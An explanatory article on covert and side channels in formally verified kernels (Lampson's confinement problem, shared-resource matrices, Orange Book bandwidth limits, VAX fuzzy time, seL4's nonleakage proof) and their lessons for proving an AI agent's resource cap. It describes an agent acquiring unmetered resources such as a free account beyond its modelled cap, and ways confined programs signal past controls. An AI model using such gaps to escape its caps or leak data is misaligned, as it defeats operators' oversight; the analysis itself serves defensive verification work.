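# Side and covert channels in formally verified systems, and what they imply for proving an AI agent's resource cap complete

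## What does it mean to prove that an AI agent stays within a resource cap?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human help. These actions use resources such as money, processor time and disk space, and a resource cap limits how much of these an agent may hold or use. Most caps exist to control spending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the case of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until their team received an invoice for $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, across 21 software frameworks. Caps are also relevant to AI safety, on the assumption that an agent with few resources can do only limited harm.

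The software that enforces such caps can have bugs, so some researchers have begun to prove mathematically that a cap holds. Operating-system researchers have been proving comparable security properties for much longer. Their proofs remain valid, but information has leaked from the verified systems by routes the proofs did not cover. Whether a proof about an agent's cap has the same weakness depends on what it establishes.

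### Models, specifications and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system has a stated property. The model describes mathematically which states the system and its surroundings can be in and what can change those states. The specification states the property in the same mathematical language. A test runs the system on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers every case the model allows, even when there are infinitely many.

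The best-known verified system is seL4, a small kernel (the most privileged part of an operating system, which keeps programs apart). In 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does only what its specification allows (Heiser 2025, *The seL4 Microkernel*). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took about 165,000 lines of proof (Donaldson 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*).

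Ratios like that kept formal verification rare. They matter less now. Donaldson found that the leading language models of late 2025 had become markedly better at writing proofs. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a conventional program checks every step and rejects a bad proof. The checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part shifts to deciding what to prove and which model of the system to prove it about.

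### Hidden channels

Much of the work on verified kernels concerns whether one program can learn another's secrets when the rules forbid it. A *covert channel* is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information against the rules. A student who coughs once for "true" and twice for "false" during an exam is using one. A *side channel* is a path through which a system leaks information without anyone deliberately sending it. For example, a passer-by who sees letters piling up at a front door can infer that the family is away. In its glossary entry for *side channel*, NIST, the US standards agency, gives a program's running time and power consumption as examples of what an attacker can observe.

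Channels are also classified by how the information travels. A *storage channel* works through stored state that one party changes and another reads. For example, two people who share a car but may not speak could signal each other through the position of the driver's seat. (NIST's entry for *covert storage channel* describes the same idea using a storage location.) A *timing channel* works through how long events take. If a clerk turns down one request at once and another only after ten minutes in the archive, the visitor can guess which file exists. Both covert and side channels can use storage or timing.

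Whether a channel uses stored state or timing matters a lot for proofs, because stored state is easier to model than time. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) observe in *BP* that almost all large proofs about information flow address storage channels and leave out timing channels.

### An agent with a cap

Take an agent with a cap of 100 dollars, 1,000 processor-hours and 10 gigabytes of storage. A proof needs a model, and a simple one will do. After step $t$, the agent's state is a vector, here a list of three numbers:

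$$r_t = (\text{dollars spent},\ \text{processor-hours used},\ \text{gigabytes stored})$$

The cap is the vector $c = (100,\ 1000,\ 10)$, and $r_t \le c$ means that each number in $r_t$ is at or below the matching number in $c$.

In the model the agent cannot act on the world directly. It sends each action it wants to take to a gate, a small program that looks up the action's cost $d$ (three numbers again) and lets the action through only if the new total stays within the cap:

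$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} r_t + d & \text{if } r_t + d \le c \\ r_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has used $(92,\ 640,\ 7)$ and requests a job that would use $(6,\ 300,\ 2)$. The total would be $(98,\ 940,\ 9)$, so the gate allows the job. If the agent then tries to buy a data set for 3 dollars, the gate blocks the purchase because the total of 101 dollars would exceed the cap, even though the agent still has hours and gigabytes left.

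The theorem is that $r_t \le c$ at every step. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The agent starts with nothing used, so $r_0 = (0,\ 0,\ 0)$, which is below $c$. Now suppose that $r_t \le c$ at some step $t$. If the gate allows the next action, then $r_{t+1} = r_t + d$, which the gate has just checked is at or below $c$. If the gate blocks the action, then $r_{t+1} = r_t$, which is at or below $c$ by assumption. In both cases $r_{t+1} \le c$, so the claim holds at every step.

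The proof assumes nothing about the agent. The same test applies to every request, whether the agent is clever, broken or malicious. This is a considerable advantage for a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Published caps are much like this one. Ye and Tan require that consumption of every resource stay at or below its budget. Their table of common resources lists tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write, and that providers bill for), calls to outside services, iterations, web searches, computing time and external cost in dollars. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, study an agent that hands parts of its work to sub-agents. Each agent has a budget for iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. They require that an agent's own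 use, plus the budgets it gives to its sub-agents, never exceed its own budget. They then prove, by induction over the tree of delegations instead of over time, that the whole group stays within the top agent's budget.

### A free account

Suppose the agent now opens a free account with a weather service. Signing up requires no money, no disk space and almost no processor time, so $d$ is practically zero and the gate allows the action. The agent can then get forecasts that it could never have computed with 1,000 processor-hours of its own. The account is harmless, but it is a resource, because the agent has it and can use it to get things done. Yet $r$ is the same after the sign-up as before.

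The proof is still correct. We can write the whole situation as a pair $(r, u)$, where $r$ is the resources that the model includes and $u$ is everything it omits, such as accounts, contacts, and the goodwill of people who answer the agent's emails. The theorem bounds only $r$, so it holds however large $u$ is.

The operator could add accounts to the list as a fourth number, with a limit of, say, five. The same induction would then work with four numbers instead of three. It would also have worked with two if somebody had forgotten storage, so a successful proof is no evidence that the list is complete.

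Ye and Tan's table has no row for accounts either, though they present it as a list of common resources and don't claim it is complete. Their contracts also name the tools an agent may use, so an operator could use them to keep an agent away from sign-up pages. This helps, but somebody then has to know everything each permitted tool can do, which is much the same problem as identifying every resource.

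### Three premises

People want to conclude that a real agent's resources are limited. This follows from the theorem only with three additional premises, which the proof does not establish.

One is the *accuracy assumption*, that the things in the model really behave as it describes. In the example, the gate must know the true cost of an action before it happens, and its running total must match the bill. Both are doubtful for today's agents. Ye and Tan point out that nobody knows how many tokens a call to a language model will use until the call returns, so a single call can break the budget and the monitor can only prevent the next one. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Talluri and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Their theorem requires every tool call to have a fixed cost, and where costs vary at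 random it becomes a bound on the expected total. Khan's cap limits the spending that the provider reports, which equals the money owed only if the provider reports truthfully. With some models, the provider also bills for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length does not restrict.

An engineer knows where to look for these gaps and can measure them. Khan ran 160 trials on live models, and reported spending never exceeded the cap.

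The *coverage assumption* is that the model contains everything that matters to the property. The free account violates this assumption because the model omits it. Measurement is harder here, because nobody meters something that is not on the list. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof that secrets do not leak assumes the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

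Even if the list is complete and every number on it is correct, the theorem must also concern the *right property*, meaning that bounding $r$ must bound what people care about. The storage figure in the example measures what the agent holds at a given moment. An agent could write and delete thousands of gigabytes over a month without ever holding more than 10, so an operator who meant to limit the data passing through the agent would have proved the wrong thing. The numbers in $r$ also don't record whether the agent spent the 100 dollars on stationery or on something illegal.

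Even experts need time to work out what a theorem means. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. The theorem about the capped agent is easier to read because it fits on one line, but it is probably no harder to read too much into it.

### How proven systems get broken

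Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the seL4 kernel controls the flow of information between programs. They give three reasons why systems with published security proofs have later been broken: the proof was logically invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the proven property was too weak or did not mean what people thought it meant.

These do not match the three premises one for one. An invalid proof is a failure of the theorem itself, not of a premise about the world. Murray and colleagues consider it a non-issue in practice when a machine has checked the proof, and it is even less likely with an induction as short as the one above. If the gate has the wrong figure for how much of the resource an action uses, an assumption was unrealistic. If the operator meant to limit traffic but limited storage, the proof was about the wrong property.

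Coverage is harder to classify, and Murray and colleagues treat gaps in the model in two ways. In their example, a processor has extra registers (small stores inside the processor) that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Those registers might carry information from one program to the next even though the proof still holds. They count this as a failure of the assumption that the hardware matches the model. The model also omits timing channels, but they discuss these as a limit on what the property covers.

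If an operator writes down "these are all the resources that matter" as an assumption, a reviewer can dispute it. Otherwise, the theorem has a narrower meaning than its readers suppose, and the reviewer may have no way to tell from the text. Heiser argues that machine-checked proof protects against unstated assumptions because a proof that depends on one will not succeed. He is right about some omissions; for example, removing the gate's test from the model above makes the induction fail. But the induction does not depend on the list of resources being complete, so it still succeeds when a resource is missing. Heiser's three assumptions for seL4 are that the hardware behaves as expected, that the specification matches expectations, and that the proof-checking software is correct. He does not list complete coverage of resources as a separate assumption.

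### Deductive proofs and inductive claims

How can a system be both proven and insecure? Murray and van Oorschot answer with a distinction from the philosophy of science. A proof is a deductive statement: it follows by logic from axioms, and it concerns a model. A claim that a real system is secure is an inductive statement: it concerns the world, and it rests on observation. (The vocabulary is awkward, since mathematical induction, the method used above, is a form of deduction. "Inductive" here means inferred from experience.)

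No observation of a real machine can refute a sound proof about a formal model of it. Rowhammer, for example, is a fault in memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. The formal model assumed that a memory cell changes only when something writes to that cell. A successful Rowhammer attack on a verified system shows that this assumption is false of the machine, but the model still has the property that was proved.

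For the capped agent, the deductive statement is that $r_t \le c$ at every step of the model. The inductive statement is roughly that this agent, on this cloud account, will command no more resources over the next month than its operator had in mind. Discovering the weather account casts doubt on the inductive statement but does not affect the theorem.

Observation can improve a model. Murray and van Oorschot consider the claim that running a certain two-line fragment of code changes only those parts of the processor's cache (its fast memory for recently used data) that the fragment's own variables can occupy. One could have proved this in a reasonable model of the cache. But after the Spectre attacks became public in January 2018, it would have been unwise to believe it of a real machine. Modern processors execute some instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program needs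 them, and this changes other parts of the cache too. A better model would include speculative execution, but Murray and van Oorschot add that researchers might still discover another processor feature next year that belongs in the model.

A proof is still useful because it narrows the search for faults. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier remark that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. For seL4 that is a large gain, since thousands of lines of C no longer need to be searched. For an agent's cap, the gain depends on how complicated the enforcement is. Enforcement is simple for a single agent. Khan found that a four-line counter kept to the budget in all 30 trials, as did a library of more than a thousand lines whose bookkeeping the compiler checks. The library helped more when several agents drew on one budget at the same time. A carelessly written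 counter overspent in all 30 of those trials, whereas the library turns the same mistake into a compile error. In both settings, though, most of the doubt was already about the list of resources rather than the arithmetic, and the proof does not reduce that doubt.

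## How did security engineers try to list every hidden channel?

Engineers doubted whether their lists were complete long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that could handle secret and unclassified data side by side, without letting programs that saw the secrets pass them on. Engineers knew how to control which program could open which file. They had more trouble with paths that nobody had designed to carry data, and for about twenty years they tried to list them all.

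### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel". It considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service might be a tax calculator, for example. Access controls can keep the calculator away from the customer's other files, but it has to see the tax figures, and it might pass them to its owner. Wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

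Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak the figures. It could keep them until its owner next called it, write them to a file, or send them in a message. It could encode them in the bill, which its owner has to see. If the system stops one program from opening a file while another has it open, the service could signal by opening and closing a file, even one it only has permission to read. It could also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, and a program running at the same time would detect the changes in the machine's speed. He credits the last two, the subtlest, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

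Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, "legitimate" channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the effect on the machine's speed. (His "covert" is narrower than the later usage, which includes storage channels.)

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation: a confined program may not call any other program. This is safe but impractical, because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be trusted, so it must block every channel. He proposed *masking* for the bill and the machine's speed, meaning that the customer decides what goes into these channels. The customer works out the bill beforehand from published prices, and the operating system holds the service to a pace the customer has specified, slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses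 if necessary. Lampson thought storage was fairly easy to deal with once somebody had identified every kind of storage in the system.

The scheme therefore depends on a complete list. Lampson wrote that the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that the designer must list and block every one. He doubted that a rigorous way to find every channel existed for any system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he assumed that his own examples were sufficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how much information the covert channels could carry.

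Engineers still needed a list of hidden channels after proving that a system satisfied a security model. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental secure kernel at MITRE, a US research organisation. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules about which security levels may read and write which objects. The kernel's designer then explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to a program without access by using up the disk quota. The proof covered only access to data objects, and nobody had thought of the quota as a data object.

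### A table of shared resources

Ten years after Lampson's note, Kemmerer (1983) described a procedure for the search in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*. The analyst lists every attribute of every resource that more than one program can use. The procedure tracks attributes rather than whole resources because one program may be able to see only a file's size, and another only whether it is locked. The attributes are the rows of a table, and the system's operations are the columns. In each cell, the analyst writes R if the operation references the attribute, meaning its behavior depends on the attribute's value, and M if the operation can modify the attribute.

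Take a disk shared by two programs. One has seen secrets and the other must not learn them. Each can use only its own files, and each file holds at most one block of data. There are three operations:

- *Save* fills an empty file. It first checks that the caller owns the file, that the file is empty and that the disk has a free block. If a check fails, nothing happens and the caller gets no message.
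- *Read* returns the contents of a file that the caller owns.
- *Delete* empties a full file that the caller owns and frees its block.

| Attribute | Save | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the file | R | R | R |
| Contents of the file | R, M | R | R, M |
| Number of free blocks | R, M | (R) | R, M |

The R in brackets comes from the next step, which looks for indirect references. Write $R(A, x)$ if operation $A$ references attribute $x$, and $M(A, x)$ if it modifies $x$. The rule is:

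$$R(A, x)\ \text{and}\ M(B, x)\ \text{and}\ R(B, y)\ \Rightarrow\ R(A, y)$$

Here Read references the contents of a file, and Save modifies them after checking the number of free blocks. So Read indirectly references the number of free blocks. A program that saves a file and reads it back can tell whether the save worked, and so whether the disk had room. The analyst applies the rule until it adds nothing new.

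A row can be a channel only if it contains both an R and an M. That rules out the owner row, because no operation changes a file's owner. The row for a file's contents has both marks, but only the file's owner can change or see the contents, so a program could signal only to itself. Both programs can change the number of free blocks and detect a change in it, so the program with the secrets can signal by taking the last free block or leaving it. This is much like the disk quota that surprised Millen.

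So far this is only a potential channel. The two programs also need a way to take turns, and Kemmerer says finding a workable scenario requires imagination and insight into the system. When he and his colleagues applied the method to a secure network computer, the fastest channel they found could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20. They redesigned the system to block the channels or slow them down.

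Sources differ on whether the method finds timing channels. The lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* say that it works only for storage channels. Kemmerer gives separate criteria for timing channels, including that both programs can consult a clock, and works through an example in which one program affects how long another waits for the processor. He had to add a row for the clock and a column for an operation that gives up the processor early, so the table can represent a timing channel only after somebody has thought of timing.

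### A missing row

Reading a file also moves the disk's arm, which carries the read head across the disk. The arm's position affects how long the next read takes. Both programs can therefore modify and reference this position, but the table above has no row for it.

The analyst cannot detect the omission from the table, because all nine cells are correct and each row can be given a verdict. The rule for indirect references does not help either, because it can only add marks to existing rows.

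Kemmerer analysed a small file system three times, from an English description, a formal specification and program code. His first table, based on the English description, had no row for "result", the answer that a program gets when it asks whether somebody has locked a file. He found this attribute when he analysed the formal specification, because the specification language required him to state explicitly where the answer goes. He also warned that limits on the size of internal tables, which appear only in the code, may create further channels. He claimed that his method increases assurance that all channels have been found, but said that it does not guarantee it.

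*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), published by the US National Computer Security Center, compares two analyses of three internal variables in Xenix, a version of Unix. One analysis used the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code. The manual-based analysis missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the cells it had filled in its table needed additional marks.

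Source code is a better basis for the search, but analysing it takes a lot of work. One manual analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Automated tools for tracing information flow reported channels that did not exist. Gligor mentions a twenty-line program for which one tool reported 117 illegal flows, 116 of them false. Even a perfect analysis of the code would miss hardware channels, such as the disk arm.

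### The Orange Book

The US government nevertheless needed a standard for buying secure computers. The Department of Defense (1985) published its evaluation criteria in the Orange Book, named after the colour of its cover. It graded systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Requirements for covert channels began at class B2, where the developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate each one's maximum bandwidth, the number of bits per second it could carry. The system also had to be able to record possible uses of these channels. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods in the analysis.

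Gligor required the search method to be repeatable so that an evaluator could judge whether a search had been thorough. Independent evaluators who start from the same documents should get the same results. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't detect a gap in the documents, because two analysts with the same incomplete manual will leave out the same row.

Bandwidth was easier to work out. Gligor gives a simple formula for a channel that carries one bit at a time:

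$$B = \frac{1}{T_s + T_r + 2T_c}$$

$T_s$ is the average time the sender needs to set the shared attribute, and $T_r$ is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit. $T_c$ is the time the processor takes to switch between programs, which it must do twice per bit. For a Secure Xenix channel that worked by filling up an internal table of files, the measured times were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds. Each bit therefore took 21.15 milliseconds, for a rate of about 47 bits per second. The calculation assumes no other program is running, since the aim is to find the maximum rate.

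The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes which leak rates are tolerable. More than 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as a common device could print it. Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

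These were guidelines, and Gligor found the lower two figures "not justified based on any specific policy". He gave two examples to show that the tolerable rate depends on the data at risk. In the first, a system processes 10,000 satellite images and a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an hour yields 18 images, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, which Gligor considered a negligible threat. In the second, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key that remains in use for eight hours. A channel running at 0.1 bits per second would leak the whole key in under eleven minutes, and a safe limit would be about 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the rate tolerated for the images.

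### The VAX security kernel

The VAX security kernel, built by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, was one of the few projects to take the top grade, A1, so seriously. It divided one machine into several simulated machines, each with its own operating system. Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* how Digital designed the hardware, the microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) and the software to meet A1's requirements.

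The worst channels were in the hardware. When several processors share a bus, the set of wires that connects them to memory, one processor's traffic delays another's. Millen says that such channels can carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Gligor notes that they appear in any system whose programs share processors, buses or memory, so rewriting the kernel's specification would not have helped.

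Disk systems save time by serving waiting requests in an order that suits the disk arm's movement instead of the order of arrival. Where one program leaves the arm can therefore affect which of another program's requests finishes first. Paul Karger and John Wray of Digital published an analysis of this channel in 1991, though Millen credits Marvin Schaefer with discovering it. The channel disproved the assumption that a program needs a clock to exploit timing, because the receiving program only has to observe the order of two events.

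*An analysis of covert timing channels* (Wray, 1991) argues that some channels have features of both storage and timing channels. It describes timing channels in terms of two clocks. A clock is any series of events that a program can observe, such as the ticks of the system clock, the completion of disk requests or the program's own turns on the processor. A timing channel exists if the receiver can compare two clocks and the sender can change the rate of one relative to the other.

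A prisoner who hears a church bell every hour can count the bells since breakfast to tell whether the cook has delayed lunch. Without the bell or anything else to compare the meals with, the prisoner couldn't detect the delay. In the disk-arm channel, the completions of the two requests serve as the bell and the meal.

Wray used this two-clock model to give a method for constructing all the timing channels in a system. The method examines every pair of clocks, so a system with ten clocks has 45 pairs to check. This is more systematic than relying on insight to find channels, but the result is complete only if the list of clocks is complete.

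To reduce what a program could learn by comparing two clocks, Wei-Ming Hu, also at Digital, developed a set of techniques called *fuzzy time*, which make all the clocks available to the program noisy. The kernel's clock ticked at random intervals, 20 milliseconds apart on average. The kernel also held back data and other signals from devices until the next tick, so that a program could not use their arrival as a more precise clock. Gligor puts the loss in system performance at 5 to 6 per cent.

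Fuzzy time reduced the leakage but did not end it. Trostle (1993) analysed a mathematical model of a system with the VAX kernel's average tick and found a remaining channel of roughly 50 bits per second, which could leak a 64-bit key in about 1.3 seconds. The Orange Book called 100 bits per second high and 1 bit per second acceptable. Trostle proposed further countermeasures, including a redesign of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next.

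Noise has a general weakness as a defence. If it flips each bit with probability $p$, independently of the others, information theory gives the share of the original rate that the channel keeps:

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When a quarter of the bits arrive wrong, the channel still keeps about 19 per cent of its error-free rate. When 45 per cent are wrong, it keeps 0.7 per cent. The rate falls to zero only when half are wrong and the output is unrelated to the input. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a suitable code can get information through however small the sender's effect on the system, as long as it is not zero.

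Developers of Multics, an early time-sharing system, saw a demonstration of a hidden channel. According to a recollection on the history site Multicians, text typed into one program appeared a little later in another, with an occasional X where a letter had gone wrong. The writer concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel.

Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) later took up fuzzy time for Xen in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*. Xen is a program that divides a machine among cloud customers, who share its processor without knowing each other.

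### From no channels to slow channels

If sharing creates channels, removing them all would mean giving up sharing. Designers can divide memory into fixed portions, for example, but then one program's portion sits idle while another runs short. Other channels come from a system's intended behaviour. Unix refuses to remove a directory that still has files in it, so in some secure versions a program could learn from the refusal that secret files were there. Closing that channel would have meant changing behaviour that ordinary programs relied on. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) observes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there is often no bug to fix.

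The Orange Book's guideline accepted this, so Lampson's easier alternative had become official policy. The guideline describes slow channels as deeply ingrained in system design and weighs the effort of removing them against the performance legitimate users would lose.

Limiting bandwidth made the problem manageable, since an engineer can measure a channel and add delays until it is slow enough. Millen mentions a system with a setting that lengthened every call to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. But he was unimpressed by the official figures. The threshold of 100 bits per second came from teletypes that had largely disappeared by the time he wrote, and even at one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes.

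The limits also applied to each channel separately. Gligor notes that the Orange Book neither required nor recommended considering channels in combination, although the bandwidths of channels used in parallel can roughly add up. Sixty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, but together they could carry 54 bits per second.

More fundamentally, the developer had to determine the bandwidth only of channels that had been identified, so a table of small numbers limits the total leakage only if it lists every channel. Some general measures, such as slowing down every system call, may also slow unlisted channels, but nobody can say by how much.

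To exploit a covert channel, an attacker has to plant a program that finds the secrets and sends them out slowly, without setting off alarms. Millen says the question of whether anyone had really tried this went unanswered for years because the subject was so sensitive. Then Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered only "Yes" at a workshop.

Proctor and Neumann wanted to change the architecture instead of slowing the channels down. They argued that a processor shared between security levels seems bound to be either impractical or insecure. Millen describes their idea as a system for sharing data between levels from a disk server, with no covert channels. Nobody built it, and Millen suspected that potential sponsors preferred to keep believing it was impossible.

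## What did the seL4 confidentiality proof establish, and what did it leave out?

Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that a whole class of channels is absent from seL4, whereas developers working under the Orange Book had searched for channels and slowed down the ones they found. The theorem covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Even the strictest levels of official evaluation schemes did not require proofs about code, and most experts had thought such proofs infeasible.

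The theorem covers storage channels, such as memory, processor registers and the kernel's own data, but not how long operations take. It assumes that all the programs running on the kernel are malicious, cooperate with each other, and know the code and configuration of the whole system. They don't know what the other programs' memory contains, and the kernel has to prevent them from learning it. The theorem also assumes that the machine has one processor, works correctly and is physically secure.

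### Partitions and permitted flows

seL4 controls access through *capabilities*. A capability is a reference to something in the system, such as a page of memory, together with rights to use it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, and they can use only the things they hold capabilities for. At startup one program holds all of them. It divides the system into *partitions*, sets up any communication between them and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on.

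Take a device with three partitions. A sensor sends readings to an encryptor, which sends encrypted readings to a radio. If $A \leadsto B$ means that $A$ may send information directly to $B$, the policy is:

$$\text{sensor} \leadsto \text{encryptor} \leadsto \text{radio}$$

The sensor may not send anything directly to the radio.

Murray and colleagues derive the policy from the capabilities. Each partition can observe its own contents, the contents of any partition whose memory it may read, and anything else the kernel reveals in response to its requests. Then $A \leadsto B$ holds if $A$'s capabilities let it change something that $B$ can observe.

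The proof also treats the scheduler as a partition. The scheduler may send information to every other partition, because a program can tell when it is running. No other partition may send information to the scheduler, since partitions could otherwise communicate by influencing the schedule. To enforce this, the team gave seL4 a new scheduler that runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, each for a fixed time.

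### Comparing two runs

Suppose two states of the system, $s$ and $t$, differ only in the sensor's reading, which is 20 degrees in $s$ and 30 degrees in $t$. If the system continues from both states and the radio ends up with different contents, the reading has influenced the radio. Noninterference is the property that what one party does or holds makes no difference to what a separated party can observe. Murray and colleagues proved a form of it called *nonleakage*, which allows such influence only along the paths in the policy.

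The definition needs some notation:

- $s \sim_p t$ means that everything partition $p$ can see is the same in both states.
- $s \sim_{\text{sched}} t$ means that the scheduler's data are the same, so the same partition is running in both states.
- $\text{sources}(n, s, p)$ is the set of partitions that may influence $p$ during the next $n$ steps from $s$, either directly or through others. It always includes $p$ itself.

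A step is everything one partition does between two ticks of the kernel's timer. (The scheduler takes its own steps in between, which the example below leaves out.) Nonleakage is the following statement, for all states $s$ and $t$ that the system can reach, every partition $p$ and every number of steps $n$:

$$s \sim_{\text{sched}} t\ \text{ and }\ s \sim_q t\ \text{ for all } q \in \text{sources}(n, s, p)\ \Rightarrow\ s' \sim_p t'$$

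Here $s'$ and $t'$ are any states the system can be in $n$ steps after $s$ and $t$. This means that if two runs start out the same for the scheduler and for everything that may influence $p$, then after $n$ steps they are also the same for $p$.

The nonleakage guarantee depends on the order in which the partitions run. If the sensor runs first and the encryptor second, a reading can get to the radio, so all three partitions are sources. Because the two starting states differ in the sensor, nonleakage doesn't require the radio to look the same at the end. If the encryptor runs first and the sensor second, the reading reaches the encryptor too late to get to the radio within two steps. The only sources are then the encryptor and the radio, which both start out the same, so the radio must look the same at the end.

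Nonleakage restricts which components can influence which others, but not what data they send. If a bug made the encryptor forward every reading unencrypted, nonleakage would still hold.

The property proved for seL4 also doesn't hide that another partition exists or has had a turn. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues define a stronger property, noninfluence, which would hide whether other partitions had acted. They suggest that the weaker property may suit systems with a fixed, known schedule, because each partition can then work out how many turns the others have had.

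### One step at a time

Nobody can check every pair of runs separately, because there are infinitely many. Murray and colleagues therefore reduced nonleakage to an *unwinding condition*, which concerns a single step. Let $r$ be the partition that is running in $s$ and $t$, and let $s'$ and $t'$ now be states one step later:

$$s \sim_{\text{sched}} t,\quad s \sim_p t\quad \text{and}\quad (r \leadsto p \Rightarrow s \sim_r t)\quad \Rightarrow\quad s' \sim_p t'$$

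What $p$ can observe after a step may depend only on what it could observe before, on the scheduler, and, if the policy allows it, on the running partition.

The unwinding condition covers one step, and induction extends it to $n$ steps. The induction starts with two runs that agree on every source of $p$. Any partition $q$ that can still influence $p$ after the first step was already a source before it, so the runs agreed on $q$ then. If the running partition may send information to $q$, it was also a source, so the runs agreed on the running partition too. By the unwinding condition, the runs still agree on $q$ after the step. Repeating this argument for all $n$ steps shows that the runs end in agreement on $p$. Nonleakage also implies the unwinding condition, so the two are equivalent.

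The team then had to prove the condition for everything the kernel does. For example, the sensor is not allowed to send to the radio. An earlier theorem about seL4 established that a program can change only what its capabilities allow, so the sensor's step leaves the radio unchanged. If the radio looked the same in both runs before the step, it looks the same afterward.

Most of the work went into steps where the running partition may send information to $p$, including when $p$ is the running partition itself. For these steps, the proof had to show that the kernel reveals only data the partition is entitled to see. This was easy for most of the kernel, which reads no confidential data, but hard for one-way messages. When the encryptor sends a message, the kernel has to check the state of the radio's mailbox, including whether anyone is waiting for a message. If the encryptor could tell whether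 the radio was waiting, the radio could send signals back to it by waiting or not waiting. The team had to prove, for every possible state of the mailbox, that the sender sees the same result.

Programs take turns using the processor's registers and a particular page of memory. The team also proved that after a switch from one partition to the next, no trace of the previous partition remains in either.

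### From the specification to the C code

All of this reasoning is about the kernel's abstract specification, 4,970 lines that describe what each operation does. Refinement carries the result over to the C code. The code $C$ refines the specification $A$ if it never does anything that the specification rules out:

$$\text{behaviours}(C) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(A)$$

An earlier project had proved this for seL4 in about 25 person-years.

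Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification requires an operation to return 0 or 1 but leaves open which one. Code that returns a bit of someone's encryption key satisfies that specification, even though it reveals part of a secret.

The unwinding condition excludes such specifications. If we apply it to two copies of the same state, so that $t = s$, every premise on the left is true, because a state always agrees with itself. The condition then requires any two possible next states to look the same to every partition. The specification may therefore leave a choice open only if no program can ever see which option the kernel took. If the specification meets this requirement, every implementation that refines it inherits nonleakage.

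The same requirement detects some omissions from the model. If the kernel bases a visible decision on data that the specification leaves out, the specification has to allow several outcomes. That is a visible choice, so the proof fails. Murray and colleagues found several cases where the C code used details of its own memory that were missing from the specification. They added the details to the specification and repaired the earlier proofs. Kemmerer's table of shared resources has no comparable check for a missing row.

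Making the specification precise enough for the information-flow proofs took about 23 person-months, and the proofs took another 26. Work on the scheduler took two more, for a total of about 51 person-months over 21 months. The new proofs ran to 27,756 lines. Murray and colleagues estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

### The channels that turned up

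The proof attempt exposed several ways for partitions to signal to each other, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One was a storage channel through object deletion, which nobody had explicitly considered before. seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so if two partitions hold capabilities to the same object, the effect of one partition's deletion depends on whether the other still has its capability.

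The team closed this channel without changing how deletion works. They require the initial program to put a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can access. Nobody can delete the spare, so no partition ever deletes the last copy. As a result, the connections between partitions must stay in place permanently.

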